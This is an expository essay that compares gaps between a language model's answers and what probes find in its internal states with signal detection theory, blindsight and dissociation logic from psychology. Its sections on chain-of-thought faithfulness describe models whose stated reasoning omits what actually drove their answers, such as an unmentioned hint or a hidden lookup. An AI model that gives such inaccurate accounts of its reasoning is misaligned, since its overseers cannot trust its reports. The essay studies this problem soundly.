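# Double dissociations between what a language model says and what its internal states encode

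## Reports, probes and two explanations of a gap

Researchers can study how a language model processes an input by reading its answer or by recording its internal states, the numbers it computes while producing that answer. A probe, a small classifier trained on these states, sometimes recovers a fact about the input that is missing from the model's answer or contradicted by it. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) report an extreme case in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 times whether a conclusion follows from some premises. It answered yes every time, although half of the conclusions did not follow. A probe on its internal states separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones almost perfectly.

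This is a probe-report gap, and it has two possible explanations. The model's words may be disconnected from its computation, in which case little it says about its input or its reasons deserves trust. Or the model may register the difference well enough but be biased toward answering yes. Psychologists have debated a similar choice for decades, because people also sometimes deny having seen something that demonstrably affected what they did next. The methods developed for that debate are the natural ones to try on models.

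### From text to answer

A model first cuts its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of its layers, usually several dozen, then computes a list of numbers for every token position. The list at one layer and one position is called an internal state (engineers also speak of the residual stream). A mechanism called attention lets the state at one position draw on the states at earlier positions but not on later ones. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains this machinery for psychologists and points out that when a prompt gives a text and then a question about it, whatever the model has computed about the text can reach the answer only through the positions that come after the text. A signal can therefore be present at one position but missing from the position where the answer forms.

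The answer forms at the last position. After the final layer, the model multiplies the state there by a large matrix and gets one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary; a further step turns the logits into probabilities. For a yes-or-no question only two of these scores matter, and their difference is the logit margin:

m = logit(yes) − logit(no) = (u_yes − u_no) · h

Here h is the final state, and u_yes and u_no are the rows of the matrix that belong to the two words. Converting scores to probabilities divides both words' shares by the same total, so m also equals log P(yes) − log P(no), and researchers can calculate it from the model's probabilities alone. If the model must choose between the two words and takes the one with the higher score, it answers yes exactly when m is above zero, so the answer doesn't show the size of the margin. A model whose margin is 9 on every valid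 conclusion and 4 on every invalid one separates the two perfectly but answers yes to both. The readout is all the computation that leads from internal states to an answer, including this final comparison of m with zero.

Models can also write out steps before they answer, which is called stated reasoning or chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical model writes that it needs the third side, works out √(25 + 144) = 13, adds the three sides and ends with 30 cm. A model produces its reply one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so later positions can use the written 13. They don't have to, because attention also lets the answer position read the question directly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026)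 accordingly distinguishes between a path that runs from the prompt through the stated reasoning to the answer and a shortcut that bypasses the written steps. Those steps can look the same whichever path the model uses.

### How researchers train and score a probe

To build a probe, researchers collect cases whose correct label they know, run the model on each, and save the internal state at one layer and one position. They then fit a logistic regression, which gives each state h the score

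p = σ(w · h + b)

with w a list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means choosing w and b so that positive cases get scores near 1 and negative cases scores near 0. The model itself stays as it was.

An internal state has so many entries that a classifier can easily fit chance patterns in the sample, and much of the skill in probing lies in preventing this. Villuri and colleagues took their problems from 30 logical structures, each filled in with 20 topics. They trained the probe on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until they had tested it on every structure. Laubrock similarly holds out whole groups of related texts, and also repeats the procedure with shuffled labels, on which a sound procedure should do no better than chance.

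Probes are usually scored by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probe on the all-yes model reached 0.964. Word overlap between premises and conclusion reached only 0.759, and a separate text-encoding model 0.642, so vocabulary alone doesn't explain the probe's score. Logic doesn't fully explain it either. A probe still reached 0.817 with the premises deleted from the prompt, because some of the spoiled conclusions sound implausible on their own.

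Comparing the probe's AUC of 0.964 with the model's 50% correct answers is a little unfair to the model, because an AUC only compares scores with one another, while the percentage correct depends on a cut-off. The probe also does well with a cut-off, getting 89.8% correct when every case with p above 0.5 counts as valid. But the fitting procedure could learn where to put the cut-off from labelled cases, whereas the model answered without any labelled examples.

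### Unfaithful or biased

The term "unfaithful" comes from research on explaining the decisions of AI systems. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They insist on separating faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. According to Barez and colleagues, an accurate explanation must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they interact to produce the decision, but it need not list every internal computation.

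They cite an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, it relies partly on something like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and partly on features that calculate. When asked how it got the answer, it describes the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying. That method is a valid way to add the two numbers, but the description omits the lookup.

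A report is unfaithful when the account it gives does not reflect what produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation is an approximation, and some input will always expose the difference between it and the real process, so no explanation would meet a strict yes-or-no standard.

Calling a report biased is a narrower claim. It means that the score behind the report carries the information, because it tends to be higher when the thing in question is present than when it is absent. But the model reports yes only when the score exceeds a cut-off, called the criterion, and that cut-off is in the wrong place. Moving it, without changing anything else in the model, would make the reports as accurate as the score allows. Moving a cut-off would not correct an explanation that describes carrying digits when the model used a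 lookup table.

A response bias is a tendency to favour one answer whatever the evidence. In a model that ranks job applicants, it would shift the verdict on every applicant in the same direction. This is different from a social bias, such as ranking applicants lower for having foreign names, which is a fault in how the model weighs the evidence about them. Laubrock, who lists words that psychologists and engineers use differently, records a third meaning from engineering, where a bias is also a constant that a network layer adds to its output, like the b in the probe's formula.

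The two explanations are compatible. If a hint in the prompt changes a model's answer but the model's written steps never mention it, those steps are unfaithful by the definition above, whatever the cause of the omission. The process that wrote the steps may have carried no trace of the hint's influence, or it may have carried a trace that fell below the model's threshold for mentioning such things. In the second case, a different question or a lower threshold might lead the model to mention the hint, so the omission alone doesn't show that the model's reports lack access to what changed its answer.

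A gap can also arise in ways that neither word covers. The signal may never reach the readout. In that case, a probe finds it at some layer and position, but the margin is no higher for true cases than for false ones, so no cut-off on the margin will help. Villuri and colleagues call this concealment, and diagnose it from a high AUC for the probe and an AUC near 0.5 for the margin. Or the model may not use what the probe finds. Laubrock stresses that a successful probe shows only that the information can be decoded, not that the model uses it. For example, a probe may well recover the number of commas in a prompt from internal states that encode the whole prompt, but this would not mean that the model was hiding the number.

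### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory distinguishes a weak signal from a high criterion. It was first used to evaluate radar, and psychologists later adapted it to perception. In *Introspection Is Signal Detection*, Morales gives the example of a passer-by who sees a vague shape in a dark alley and judges that the alley is empty. If the passer-by has heard that a robber is loose in the neighbourhood, they judge from the same shape that someone is there, because they now require less evidence. Morales extends the theory to people's reports about their own pains and mental images, where a conservative introspector may deny a faint pain that a more liberal one would report. The theory's calculations require only a graded quantity and a cut-off, so they can also be applied to a logit margin, with zero as the cut-off.

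In the standard task a signal is present on some trials and absent on others, and the observer says yes or no. The hit rate H is the share of yes answers when the signal is present; the false-alarm rate F is the share of yes answers when it is absent. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the picture behind the calculations. Each trial produces some value of an internal quantity. Noise spreads these values into two bell curves, one for trials with the signal and one for trials without, and the observer says yes whenever the value exceeds the criterion. Lowering the criterion raises hits and false alarms together. To get more hits and fewer false alarms at once, the two curves must overlap less. Hence two separate measures:

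d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.02) is about −2.05. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and when it is 0 the observer cannot tell signal from noise. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those centres. It is positive for an observer who is reluctant to say yes and negative for one who says it too readily.

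Suppose two reporters are each tested on 100 cases with the signal and 100 without. The first says yes to 30 of the cases with the signal and 2 of those without. The z values are about −0.52 and −2.05, so its d′ is about 1.53 and its c about 1.29. The second says yes to 78 and 22. Its z values are about 0.77 and −0.77, so its d′ is about 1.54 and its c is 0. The two are about equally sensitive, but the first says yes 32 times and the second 100 times. Percent correct hides their similar sensitivity, because it is 64% for the first and 78% for the second. Someone who looked only at the first reporter's 70 misses would probably conclude that it could barely detect the signal.

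If the two curves are normal and equally wide, d′ converts into an AUC by the formula AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. Both reporters have an AUC of about 0.86. The conversion puts a probe's AUC and a reporter's d′ on the same scale, but it depends on the assumption about the curves, as does the claim that d′ is independent of the criterion. A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates cannot test that assumption. The test requires graded responses, such as confidence ratings, which give one pair of rates for each possible cut-off. Collecting graded responses from people makes an experiment longer, but a model's margin is already graded.

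The plain yes-or-no version of the method fails for the all-yes model, whose hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 1, because z(1) is infinite. Most researchers set d′ to 0 in this case. A common correction, which adds half a yes to each count and one trial to each total, gives the same d′ and, with 600 trials of each kind, a c of about −3.1, which reflects the number of trials as much as anything about the model. A d′ of 0 here doesn't show that the model lacks sensitivity, because a reporter with no sensitivity would produce the same 1,200 yeses as one with excellent sensitivity whose criterion lies below every value it encounters. Only the scores underlying the answers can distinguish the two.

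Less extreme pairs are easy to find among real models. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark on which a model must decide whether a request calls for an external software tool. Two models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples. Dong and colleagues also shifted the criterion deliberately by steering a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, which means adding a chosen direction to its internal states without changing its weights. The model's rate of calling the tool rose from 37% to 55%, and its criterion c fell from 0.39 to −0.13. When they trained models to imitate their own steered copies, the criterion shifted with no significant change in sensitivity.

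The midpoint between the curves depends on which examples a benchmark contains, so a c of 0.4 on two different sets of questions need not describe the same degree of caution. The criterion also reflects any bias in the response, including a preference for one of the answer words. Dong and colleagues separated this preference from reluctance to act, using their own test of whether it would be wise to use a physical tool, such as a humidifier in a dry room. They also reversed the questions to ask whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" endorsed using it. Of 16 models, 12 remained reluctant to endorse the action after the researchers accounted for the word preference. The other four had a threshold close to neutral and a strong preference for the word "no", and had looked reluctant to act only because "no" was also the answer that meant doing nothing in the original wording.

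## Response bias in human reports of not seeing

By the late nineteenth century, psychologists were comparing people's reports with their guesses. Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2024), in *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, describe an early experiment on touch in which Peirce and Jastrow used themselves as subjects. They felt a light pressure on a finger, followed by a slightly stronger or weaker one, and rated their sense of the difference from 0 to 3. Even when they rated it 0, they guessed correctly well over half the time. Boris Sidis later showed people letters and digits from so far away that they reported seeing only a blurred spot. They too guessed better than chance, and Sidis inferred that a "secondary subwaking self" perceives what the waking self cannot.

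In 1960 the psychologist Charles Eriksen reviewed this literature and offered a plainer explanation. People who say "I saw nothing" may have seen something but not been sure enough to report it. Suppose a distant card gives someone a faint visual impression. If they claim to see things only when they are fairly certain, they will deny seeing the card. But they can still use the impression when they have to guess, because guessing doesn't require certainty. Phillips and Block call this the problem of the criterion. One would expect a denial followed by a good guess whether the perception was unconscious or merely faint, so we can't tell from this pattern which it was.

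### Subjective and objective thresholds

A stimulus is below the subjective threshold if the observer reports no experience of it. It is below the objective threshold if the observer, when forced to choose, cannot discriminate it better than chance. Many faint stimuli fall between the two thresholds, since people deny seeing them but guess them correctly more often than chance. Researchers disagree about whether people are aware of these stimuli.

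Schmidt (2015) argues in *Invisible Stimuli, Implicit Thresholds* that researchers should not take "not seen" literally. An observer using a strict criterion might report "not seen" on the same evidence that would count as "seen" under a more lenient one. Experimenters can count an observer's mistakes about whether a stimulus was present, but they can't count how often "not seen" misdescribes the observer's experience, because they have no independent record of that experience. Schmidt mainly criticizes the practice of keeping only the "not seen" trials and calling them unconscious.

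Defenders of subjective reports reply that the objective measure rests on the unproven assumption that being able to discriminate a stimulus is the same as being aware of it. They also think the measure is too strict. Researchers have to use very weak stimuli to bring forced choices down to chance, and these stimuli may be too weak even for unconscious processing. Micher, Mazenko and Lamy (2024), in *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception*, point out that a blindfold would also guarantee chance performance, but would leave no processing of the stimulus to study.

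### Measuring the criterion or removing it

The simplest precaution is to include catch trials, in which no stimulus appears. Without them, a researcher can count hits but not false alarms, and so can't tell whether a low hit rate comes from poor vision or from caution about reporting. Catch trials also show how often someone reports an experience when nothing was shown. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, tested a patient, SL, who rated empty trials as "no experience" 98.75% of the time in an orientation task but only 70% in a contrast task. Her report of a faint glimpse is therefore weaker evidence of seeing in the contrast task.

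Two-interval forced choice removes the effect of the criterion instead of measuring it. A stimulus appears in one of two periods, and the observer says which. Because the observer only has to pick the period with the stronger evidence, a general reluctance to say yes affects both periods equally and cancels out. Under the equal-width model, the difference between the two pieces of evidence has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so the proportion correct is Φ(d′/√2), which is also the formula for the AUC. Forcing an answer about a single stimulus doesn't remove response bias in this way, because someone who must call one line red or blue may still prefer to say blue.

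With confidence ratings, a researcher can count only the top rating as a yes, then the top two, and so on. The resulting pairs of hit and false-alarm rates trace a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, and the area under it is the AUC. An observer who becomes more cautious moves along the same curve, while one who loses sensitivity moves to a lower curve, nearer the diagonal that guessing produces.

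Researchers can also shift the criterion deliberately, by changing how often the stimulus appears or what each kind of mistake costs. For an observer who wants the highest average payoff, the best criterion under the equal-width model is

c = ln(β) / d′

where β is the odds that the stimulus is absent, multiplied by the ratio of what is at stake in answering correctly on absent and on present trials. Suppose the stakes are equal, d′ is 1.5 and the stimulus appears on one trial in five. Then β is 4 and c is about 0.92, so the observer reports only 43% of the stimuli. If the stimulus appears on half the trials, the same observer reports 77%. Rarity alone can therefore produce many denials, even from someone with no reluctance to admit seeing things.

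### Blindsight

People with damage to the primary visual cortex often report being blind in part of their visual field. Some can still discriminate stimuli there when forced to choose, an ability known as blindsight. The most studied patient, GY, lost nearly all of his left primary visual cortex after a traffic accident at age eight, and says he has lost all vision to his right.

In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, Phillips argues that blindsight patients like GY have severely impaired conscious vision, which they don't acknowledge because their criterion for reporting it is so conservative. The best evidence for such a criterion is in *Blindsight and visual awareness*, where Azzopardi and Cowey gave GY both yes-or-no and forced-choice tasks. His criterion, measured as c, was about 2 when he had to say whether a stimulus was there and about 0 when he had to choose.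 With a d′ of 1.5 and a criterion of 2, an observer says yes to about 11% of stimuli and to almost no empty trials, and so is correct 55% of the time. The same observer would be correct 86% of the time in a two-interval forced choice.

GY's reports also depend on what he is asked to report. Stoerig and Barth flashed a bright white stimulus at many places in his blind field and asked him to press a button when he saw something. He hardly responded, except near the centre of his gaze, where some of the corresponding cortex survives. When they asked him to press when he was aware of something, he responded over large parts of the field. Phillips interprets this as a shift in criterion, because the experience is so unlike normal vision that GY hesitates to call it seeing.

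The same idea can explain a result that others have taken as proof of unconscious vision. Persaud and Cowey asked GY to name the quadrant in which a striped patch did not appear. With high-contrast patches in his blind field, he wrongly named the patch's actual location 62% of the time, almost as often as when asked to name it (64%). They reasoned that he would have avoided its location if he had been conscious of the patch. Phillips suggests that GY followed a natural rule of picking the quadrant with the stronger evidence and switching only if he saw the patch. If his criterion for "seeing" was very high, he would rarely switch.

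In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Michel and Lau reply to Phillips with an experiment that used weaker stimuli in GY's good field, so that he discriminated equally well in both fields. He reported awareness on 43% of trials in the good field and 3% in the blind field. If the evidence for presence was also equally strong in both fields, his criterion must have differed between them by about 1.7 standard deviations within one session. General caution about reporting awareness cannot explain this difference, although Phillips can say that the two experiences differ in kind and that GY applies a different standard to each.

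GY's bets are harder to explain this way. He bet high as often in the blind field as in the sighted field, so he was no more cautious about money there, but his high bets matched his correct answers less closely. He seemed to know that he was doing well overall without knowing on which trials. Michel and Lau also doubt that his "aware" responses are strong evidence that he consciously saw the stimuli. He may have learned to notice side effects of a stimulus, such as his own eye movements, from which he could tell that something had appeared but not what it was. An experience with no more specific content than that could not explain how he discriminates specific features.

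A change of criterion should not affect sensitivity. In the blindsight patient GY, this held for moving targets but not for static ones. Azzopardi and Cowey's *Is blindsight like normal, near-threshold vision?* (1997) found that he was more sensitive to static targets in forced choice than in the yes-or-no task, even after correcting for the √2 advantage expected in forced choice. His intact visual field showed no such difference. Yoshida and Isa's *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* (2015) found the same pattern in two macaques with damage to the visual cortex on one side. These results suggest that some information may guide a choice but be unable to support a report that a target is present.

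Azzopardi and Cowey later suggested an explanation that doesn't require a second signal. If GY's criterion varies from trial to trial, it adds noise in the yes-or-no task but not in forced choice, which doesn't use a criterion. If the criterion's standard deviation is s, in units of the sensory noise, the measured d′ falls to d′/√(1 + s²). When s is 1, a true d′ of 1.5 is therefore measured as 1.06. The order of GY's responses is consistent with a varying criterion. Michel and Lau ask why this would affect static targets but not moving ones. They suggest that GY may have no conscious experience of static targets on which to base a stable criterion, in which case the variation would be a symptom of missing awareness. Alternatively, he might have had more practice with motion, which they consider plausible but so far speculative.

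### Equal accuracy with different reports

GY is one patient with an unusual brain, but Lau and Passingham (2006) looked for a similar pattern in healthy observers, in *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*. They briefly showed a square or a diamond, followed by a mask, a second figure that interferes with seeing the first. Observers named the shape and then reported whether they had seen it or guessed. The interference doesn't steadily weaken as the mask comes later, so Lau and Passingham could find two delays, of about 33 and 100 milliseconds, at which observers named the shape equally well but reported seeing it less often at the shorter delay. Brain scans linked this difference in reports to activity in part of the prefrontal cortex. FORRT's database of replications lists one repetition, by Maniscalco and Lau (2016), as successful.

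Phillips objects that the two delays produce different appearances. At the shorter delay, the shape and the mask fuse into a single object, from which an observer can work out what the shape was without seeing it separately. At the longer delay, they look like two objects. Observers will naturally be stricter about reporting that they saw the shape at the shorter delay. Balsdon and Azzopardi repeated the experiment in *Absolute and relative blindsight*, and the effect disappeared when they measured performance with a bias-free forced choice. Accuracy at naming a single shape had not been a neutral measure of observers' sensitivity, so the original experiment may not have matched sensitivity across the two delays.

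Peters and Lau (2015) removed the criterion from the subjective report as well. Their observers judged the tilt of a masked pattern in each of two intervals, only one of which contained a pattern, and then said in which interval they felt more confident. Because the observers only compared their confidence in the two judgements, they didn't need to decide how much confidence would count as seeing. If people could discriminate tilt without any awareness, then at some stimulus strength they should have judged it above chance but been unable to say which judgement deserved more confidence. Peters and Lau found no such strength, and their observers behaved much like an ideal observer with full access to the evidence. Phillips (2021), in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*, discusses this study in arguing that researchers should assume only conscious perception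 until they have to add an unconscious kind. The result counts against many older claims about masked stimuli, but it concerns confidence, which GY's betting shows can be high overall without awareness, and it comes from people with intact brains.

### Inattentional blindness

About half of the people who count basketball passes in a video fail to report a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Psychologists usually conclude that these people did not see it, based on one yes-or-no question about whether they noticed anything unusual. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) tested that conclusion in five experiments with 25,000 people.

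In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared near the left or right edge. Of 374 people, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told them about the line and asked which side it had been on, and 63.6% of them answered correctly. In a larger experiment, the 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing still located the line better than chance as a group (d′ = 0.34).

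Three of the experiments also included people who saw no extra object, which provided the false-alarm rate missing from earlier research. In the last and largest, a coloured shape crossed the screen for five seconds while people counted how often white squares bounced off the edges. About 71% of those shown the shape reported noticing an extra object, as did 7% of those not shown it. This gives a d′ of 2.01 and a c of 0.45, a clearly conservative criterion. But bias accounts for only part of the denials. An unbiased observer with the same d′ would still miss the shape about 16% of the time, so removing the bias would roughly halve the 29% who denied noticing it and more than double the false alarms.

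The people who denied noticing this shape also retained very little information about it. Their d′ was 0.12 for colour and 0.23 for shape, equivalent to about 52% and 55% correct for someone who favours neither answer. They also could not say which side it had appeared on.

Each person can be surprised only once, so Nartker and colleagues pooled everyone's single answers as if they came from one observer. Pooling hides how the information was spread across people, so the 63.6% score in the first experiment could mean that everyone had a weak impression, or that 27% knew the answer and the rest guessed. Nartker and colleagues stress that a wrong answer doesn't prove that an individual was blind to the object, since noise or a slip of the hand can also cause one. They also concede that unconscious processing might explain the correct answers. They prefer a conscious explanation because they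 regard deliberate reports of a visible feature as evidence of awareness unless there is good reason to think otherwise.

### Guesses that draw on unconscious processing

Micher and colleagues believe they have found such a reason, though with a different stimulus. They showed 40 students an animal's name for 58 milliseconds between two masks, usually followed by a clearly visible second name. The students judged whether the second animal was larger than a shoebox, then rated how visible the first name had been. Earlier work in the same laboratory had found that names people saw influenced both fast and slow judgements of the second name, while names they rated as invisible influenced only fast ones.

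The new experiment reproduced this difference. Micher and colleagues argue that if the students had consciously glimpsed many of the names they rated "invisible", those names should have influenced slow judgements too. On a fifth of the trials, a row of letters replaced the second name, and the students had to judge the first one instead. They performed better than chance even when they rated it as invisible. They did not know in advance which name they would judge, so they had no reason to attend to the first one differently on these trials. Micher and colleagues conclude that unconscious processing had improved the guesses.

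The inference holds only if even a faint conscious glimpse would affect slow judgements. If the glimpse's influence also fades quickly, the students may have had weak experiences that they rated as nothing. Still, the result makes it unsafe to treat all above-chance guessing as a sign of awareness.

### How a report of seeing arises

Maniscalco and Lau used their data from the masking experiment to compare three kinds of model. In a single-channel model, one internal quantity determines both what the observer chooses and whether they report seeing the stimulus, with separate cut-offs for the two. This formalizes the criterion account. A dual-channel model has two independent streams of evidence that contribute differently to choices and reports, so a person could choose well using a stream that hardly affects their report. In a hierarchical model, an early stage gathers the evidence for the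 choice and a later stage evaluates that evidence to produce the report. Information can be lost between the two stages, and the later stage can add noise.

The hierarchical models fit the data best after allowing for model complexity. The two mask delays differed in how often observers reported seeing the shape and in how well their visibility ratings predicted whether they had named it correctly. Moving a cut-off does not on its own explain the second difference, which resembles the mismatch between GY's bets and his answers. In *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space*, Fleming (2020) develops a hierarchical theory in which the later stage decides whether there is any perceptual content at all. In this theory, a report of seeing nothing is a different kind of judgement from a report of seeing a square, because "present" covers far more possible contents than "absent".

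A shift in the criterion, c, may not reflect a bias in reporting, even when it fits the data perfectly. Michel and Lau distinguish the response criterion, which determines what a person says, from a perceptual criterion, the level sensory activity must exceed before the person experiences anything. In the sound-induced flash illusion, extra beeps shift the measured criterion, even though people seem to see a different number of flashes. Jin and Glickfeld shifted the measured criterion in mice by manipulating neurons in the primary visual cortex, with little effect on sensitivity. The manipulation varied unpredictably from one stimulus to the next, so the mice could not have adjusted their decision rule in time.

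Phillips regards a second criterion as an unnecessary complication and thinks GY's responses to differently worded instructions are much easier to explain as changes in what he is willing to say. That is a fair reading of those responses, but it explains less well why his reports collapse in one half of his visual field while his willingness to bet does not. The calculation that gives a c of 2 is the same whether GY has faint experiences that he declines to call seeing or has signals in his visual system that never become experiences.

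## What a double dissociation proves, and on which assumptions

Correcting for the criterion improves a single measure of awareness, but GY's case suggests that the correction can't establish why someone denies seeing something. Psychologists can learn more by comparing two measures as conditions change. A direct measure is a task meant to show what the observer is aware of, such as naming a briefly flashed shape. An indirect measure is an effect on behaviour showing that the observer's visual system processed the shape. The usual one is priming, in which the flashed shape speeds up or slows down the response to whatever comes next. Researchers call it a dissociation when the two measures don't change together.

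### Simple, sensitivity and double dissociations

Schmidt (2008), in *Measuring unconscious cognition*, explains what such results can prove, using a framework he developed with Dirk Vorberg. Each measure may depend on conscious information, unconscious information or both. The framework assumes weak monotonicity, which means that, averaged over many trials, more conscious information either raises a measure or leaves it unchanged. A sceptic about unconscious processing can then hypothesise that conscious information alone determines both measures.

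In a simple dissociation, the indirect measure shows an effect while the direct measure stays at chance. This refutes the sceptic only if chance performance means that the observer has no conscious information. The direct measure must therefore be exhaustive, meaning that any increase in conscious information, however small, raises it. Schmidt compares an ordinary measure to an old barometer, whose needle generally follows the air pressure but sometimes sticks until someone taps the case. Suppose that a single source starts to produce priming at a strength of 1 but doesn't help anyone name the shape until it reaches 3. At a strength of 2, it will produce priming while naming stays at chance, although both tasks depend on the same source.

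A measure can also fail to be exhaustive by leaving something out. Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, therefore divide exhaustiveness into two requirements. The observer's answers must draw on every piece of conscious information relevant to the research question, and they must respond to any change in each piece. They think no real psychophysical task can meet the second requirement.

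If an indirect measure is exclusive, meaning that conscious information can't affect it, then any effect on it demonstrates unconscious processing, and a simple dissociation isn't needed. Schmidt proposes the start of a fast pointing movement as a candidate. In his experiments, people pointed at a coloured target that followed a prime of the same or the other colour. If the prime was misleading, the finger first moved towards it and then reversed direction. The earliest part of the movement depended only on the prime, regardless of the mask or how soon it appeared. Some theories hold that awareness requires feedback between brain areas, and there seems to be little time for feedback before the finger starts moving. The case for treating this measure as exclusive therefore depends on those theories being right.

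A sensitivity dissociation requires the indirect effect to be larger than the direct effect, but the direct effect need not be zero. To compare the two, researchers must express both on the same scale, such as d′. They must also assume that the direct measure is at least as sensitive to conscious information as the indirect measure. Otherwise, the indirect effect might be larger only because the indirect task is more sensitive to conscious information.

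In a double dissociation, a manipulation raises one measure and lowers the other. Inferring a second source of information from this pattern requires only weak monotonicity with respect to conscious information, meaning that neither measure falls when conscious information increases. Unconscious information may affect the two measures in any way, and may even suppress conscious information. Because the direct measure has to change, the observer must be aware of the stimulus to some degree in at least one condition, so the evidence doesn't depend on finding a stimulus that nobody can see.

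### The proof

Suppose that one source, with strength s, determines both measures. The direct score is D = f(s) and the indirect score is I = g(s), and neither f nor g ever falls as s rises. Researchers then find a higher direct score in condition 1 than in condition 2, but a lower indirect score:

D₁ > D₂ and I₁ < I₂

1. If s₁ were equal to s₂ or smaller, f could not give condition 1 the higher direct score. So s₁ > s₂.
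2. If s₁ were equal to s₂ or larger, g could not give condition 1 the lower indirect score. So s₁ < s₂.
3. Both can't be true, so no single source of this kind produced the two scores.

The functions f and g can have any shape that never slopes downward, including flat stretches, and they need not resemble each other, so the direct score can be a d′ and the indirect score a time in milliseconds. But f and g must stay the same across conditions. If people change how they do one of the tasks between conditions, the argument fails at step 1 or step 2. Both differences must also be real, because noise can easily push two nearly equal scores in opposite directions.

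Stein and Sterzer (2014), in *Unconscious processing under interocular suppression*, show why weaker patterns of results don't rule out a single source. In the technique they discuss, patterns flashed to one eye hide a picture shown to the other, sometimes for several seconds, and researchers time how long the picture takes to become visible. In a control condition, both eyes see the picture fade in over the patterns. Many researchers had found that some pictures, such as certain faces, became visible sooner under suppression, with a smaller effect or none in the control condition, and concluded that the visual system had processed the hidden pictures unconsciously. Stein and Sterzer object that some pictures may simply be easier to detect, and that the suppression condition may be more sensitive to this difference. The objection would fail if, for example, people detected neutral words better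 than negative ones under suppression but worse in the control condition, because an ordinary difference in detectability should favor the same words in both conditions.

### Both tasks must concern the same distinction

The proof is of little use if the two tasks require judgments about different things. In a study that Schmidt criticizes, Dehaene and colleagues had people judge quickly whether a digit was above or below five. A masked digit came first, and responses were faster when it fell on the same side of five. To test awareness, the researchers asked people to detect the masked digits against an empty background and to tell them apart from random letter strings. Neither awareness task required people to judge whether the masked digit was above or below five, the distinction that produced the priming. A person could fail to notice a digit and fail to know its size for quite different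 reasons.

The responses in the two tasks have to match as well. Neumann and Klotz showed a square and a diamond side by side, and people pressed one key or the other depending on which was on the left. Before this pair, a smaller one appeared, either in the same order, in the reverse order, or as two identical shapes. In the awareness test, people had to say whether the smaller pair was mixed or identical, so both mixed orders required the same key. Schmidt considers this rule more complex and presumably harder to follow, which could lower scores on the awareness test even if people were aware of the shapes. He recommends that both tasks use the same stimuli, responses and assignment of stimuli to responses.

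One of Schmidt's own studies shows that the meaning of a double dissociation can depend on which question people are asked. He and his colleagues used an illusion in which shading makes one grey surface look lighter than another. People's judgements of lightness followed the illusion, but the surfaces' priming effects followed their contrast with the immediate background, and under some conditions ran opposite to the judgements. The researchers concluded that lightness was perceived consciously and contrast was processed unconsciously. Schmidt and Biafora now call that conclusion exaggerated, because anyone can easily say whether a grey patch is brighter or darker than its background. If the researchers had asked for that judgement, it would have agreed with the priming. The double dissociation was real, but it was between awareness of lightness and awareness of contrast.

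Even when a question is well chosen, people may not use the intended information to answer it. Schmidt and Biafora build on an observation by Daniel Kahneman, who called the information an observer actually uses the criterion content of the task. Someone who has to say whether a masked shape was a square or a diamond may watch one spot on the screen for a flicker that only squares produce. Others notice which finger is about to move and answer with that finger. A person who saw no shape can answer correctly using either strategy.

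### Priming that grows while identification falls

The best-known double dissociation in this field comes from *Different time courses for visual perception and action priming* (Vorberg, Mattler and colleagues, 2003). People pressed a key to show which way a target arrow pointed. A smaller arrow, the prime, appeared just before the target and pointed the same way or the opposite way. The target also masked the prime by metacontrast, which means that its inner edge fitted closely around the prime. In a separate task, people tried to say which way the prime had pointed.

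A prime that points the same way as the target speeds up the response, and one that points the other way slows it down. The difference between the two response times is the priming effect. *Dos and don'ts in response priming research* (Schmidt, Haberkamp and Schmidt, 2011) explains that the prime activates its assigned response until the target takes over. The effect therefore grows with the delay between prime and target, up to about 100 milliseconds. Recordings over the motor cortex support this account, since preparation begins in the hand assigned to the prime and only later switches to the hand assigned to the target.

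A mask usually hides the prime best when it follows at once, so the prime becomes easier to see as the delay between them grows. Under some conditions, however, metacontrast masking is strongest at a delay of about 50 milliseconds, so visibility falls before it rises again. Researchers can then use the range of delays in which priming should grow while visibility declines.

In one of the experiments Schmidt describes, the prime lasted 17 milliseconds and the mask 140. People identified the prime's direction no better than chance in over 3,000 trials each, yet priming grew with the delay. This is an unusually well-measured simple dissociation. Another experiment combined primes of 14 and 42 milliseconds with masks of the same two durations. People identified short primes poorly when the mask was long, though slightly better at longer delays, and better overall when the mask was short. They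 identified long primes almost perfectly when the mask was short. When both prime and mask were long, identification fell markedly as the delay grew and then recovered.

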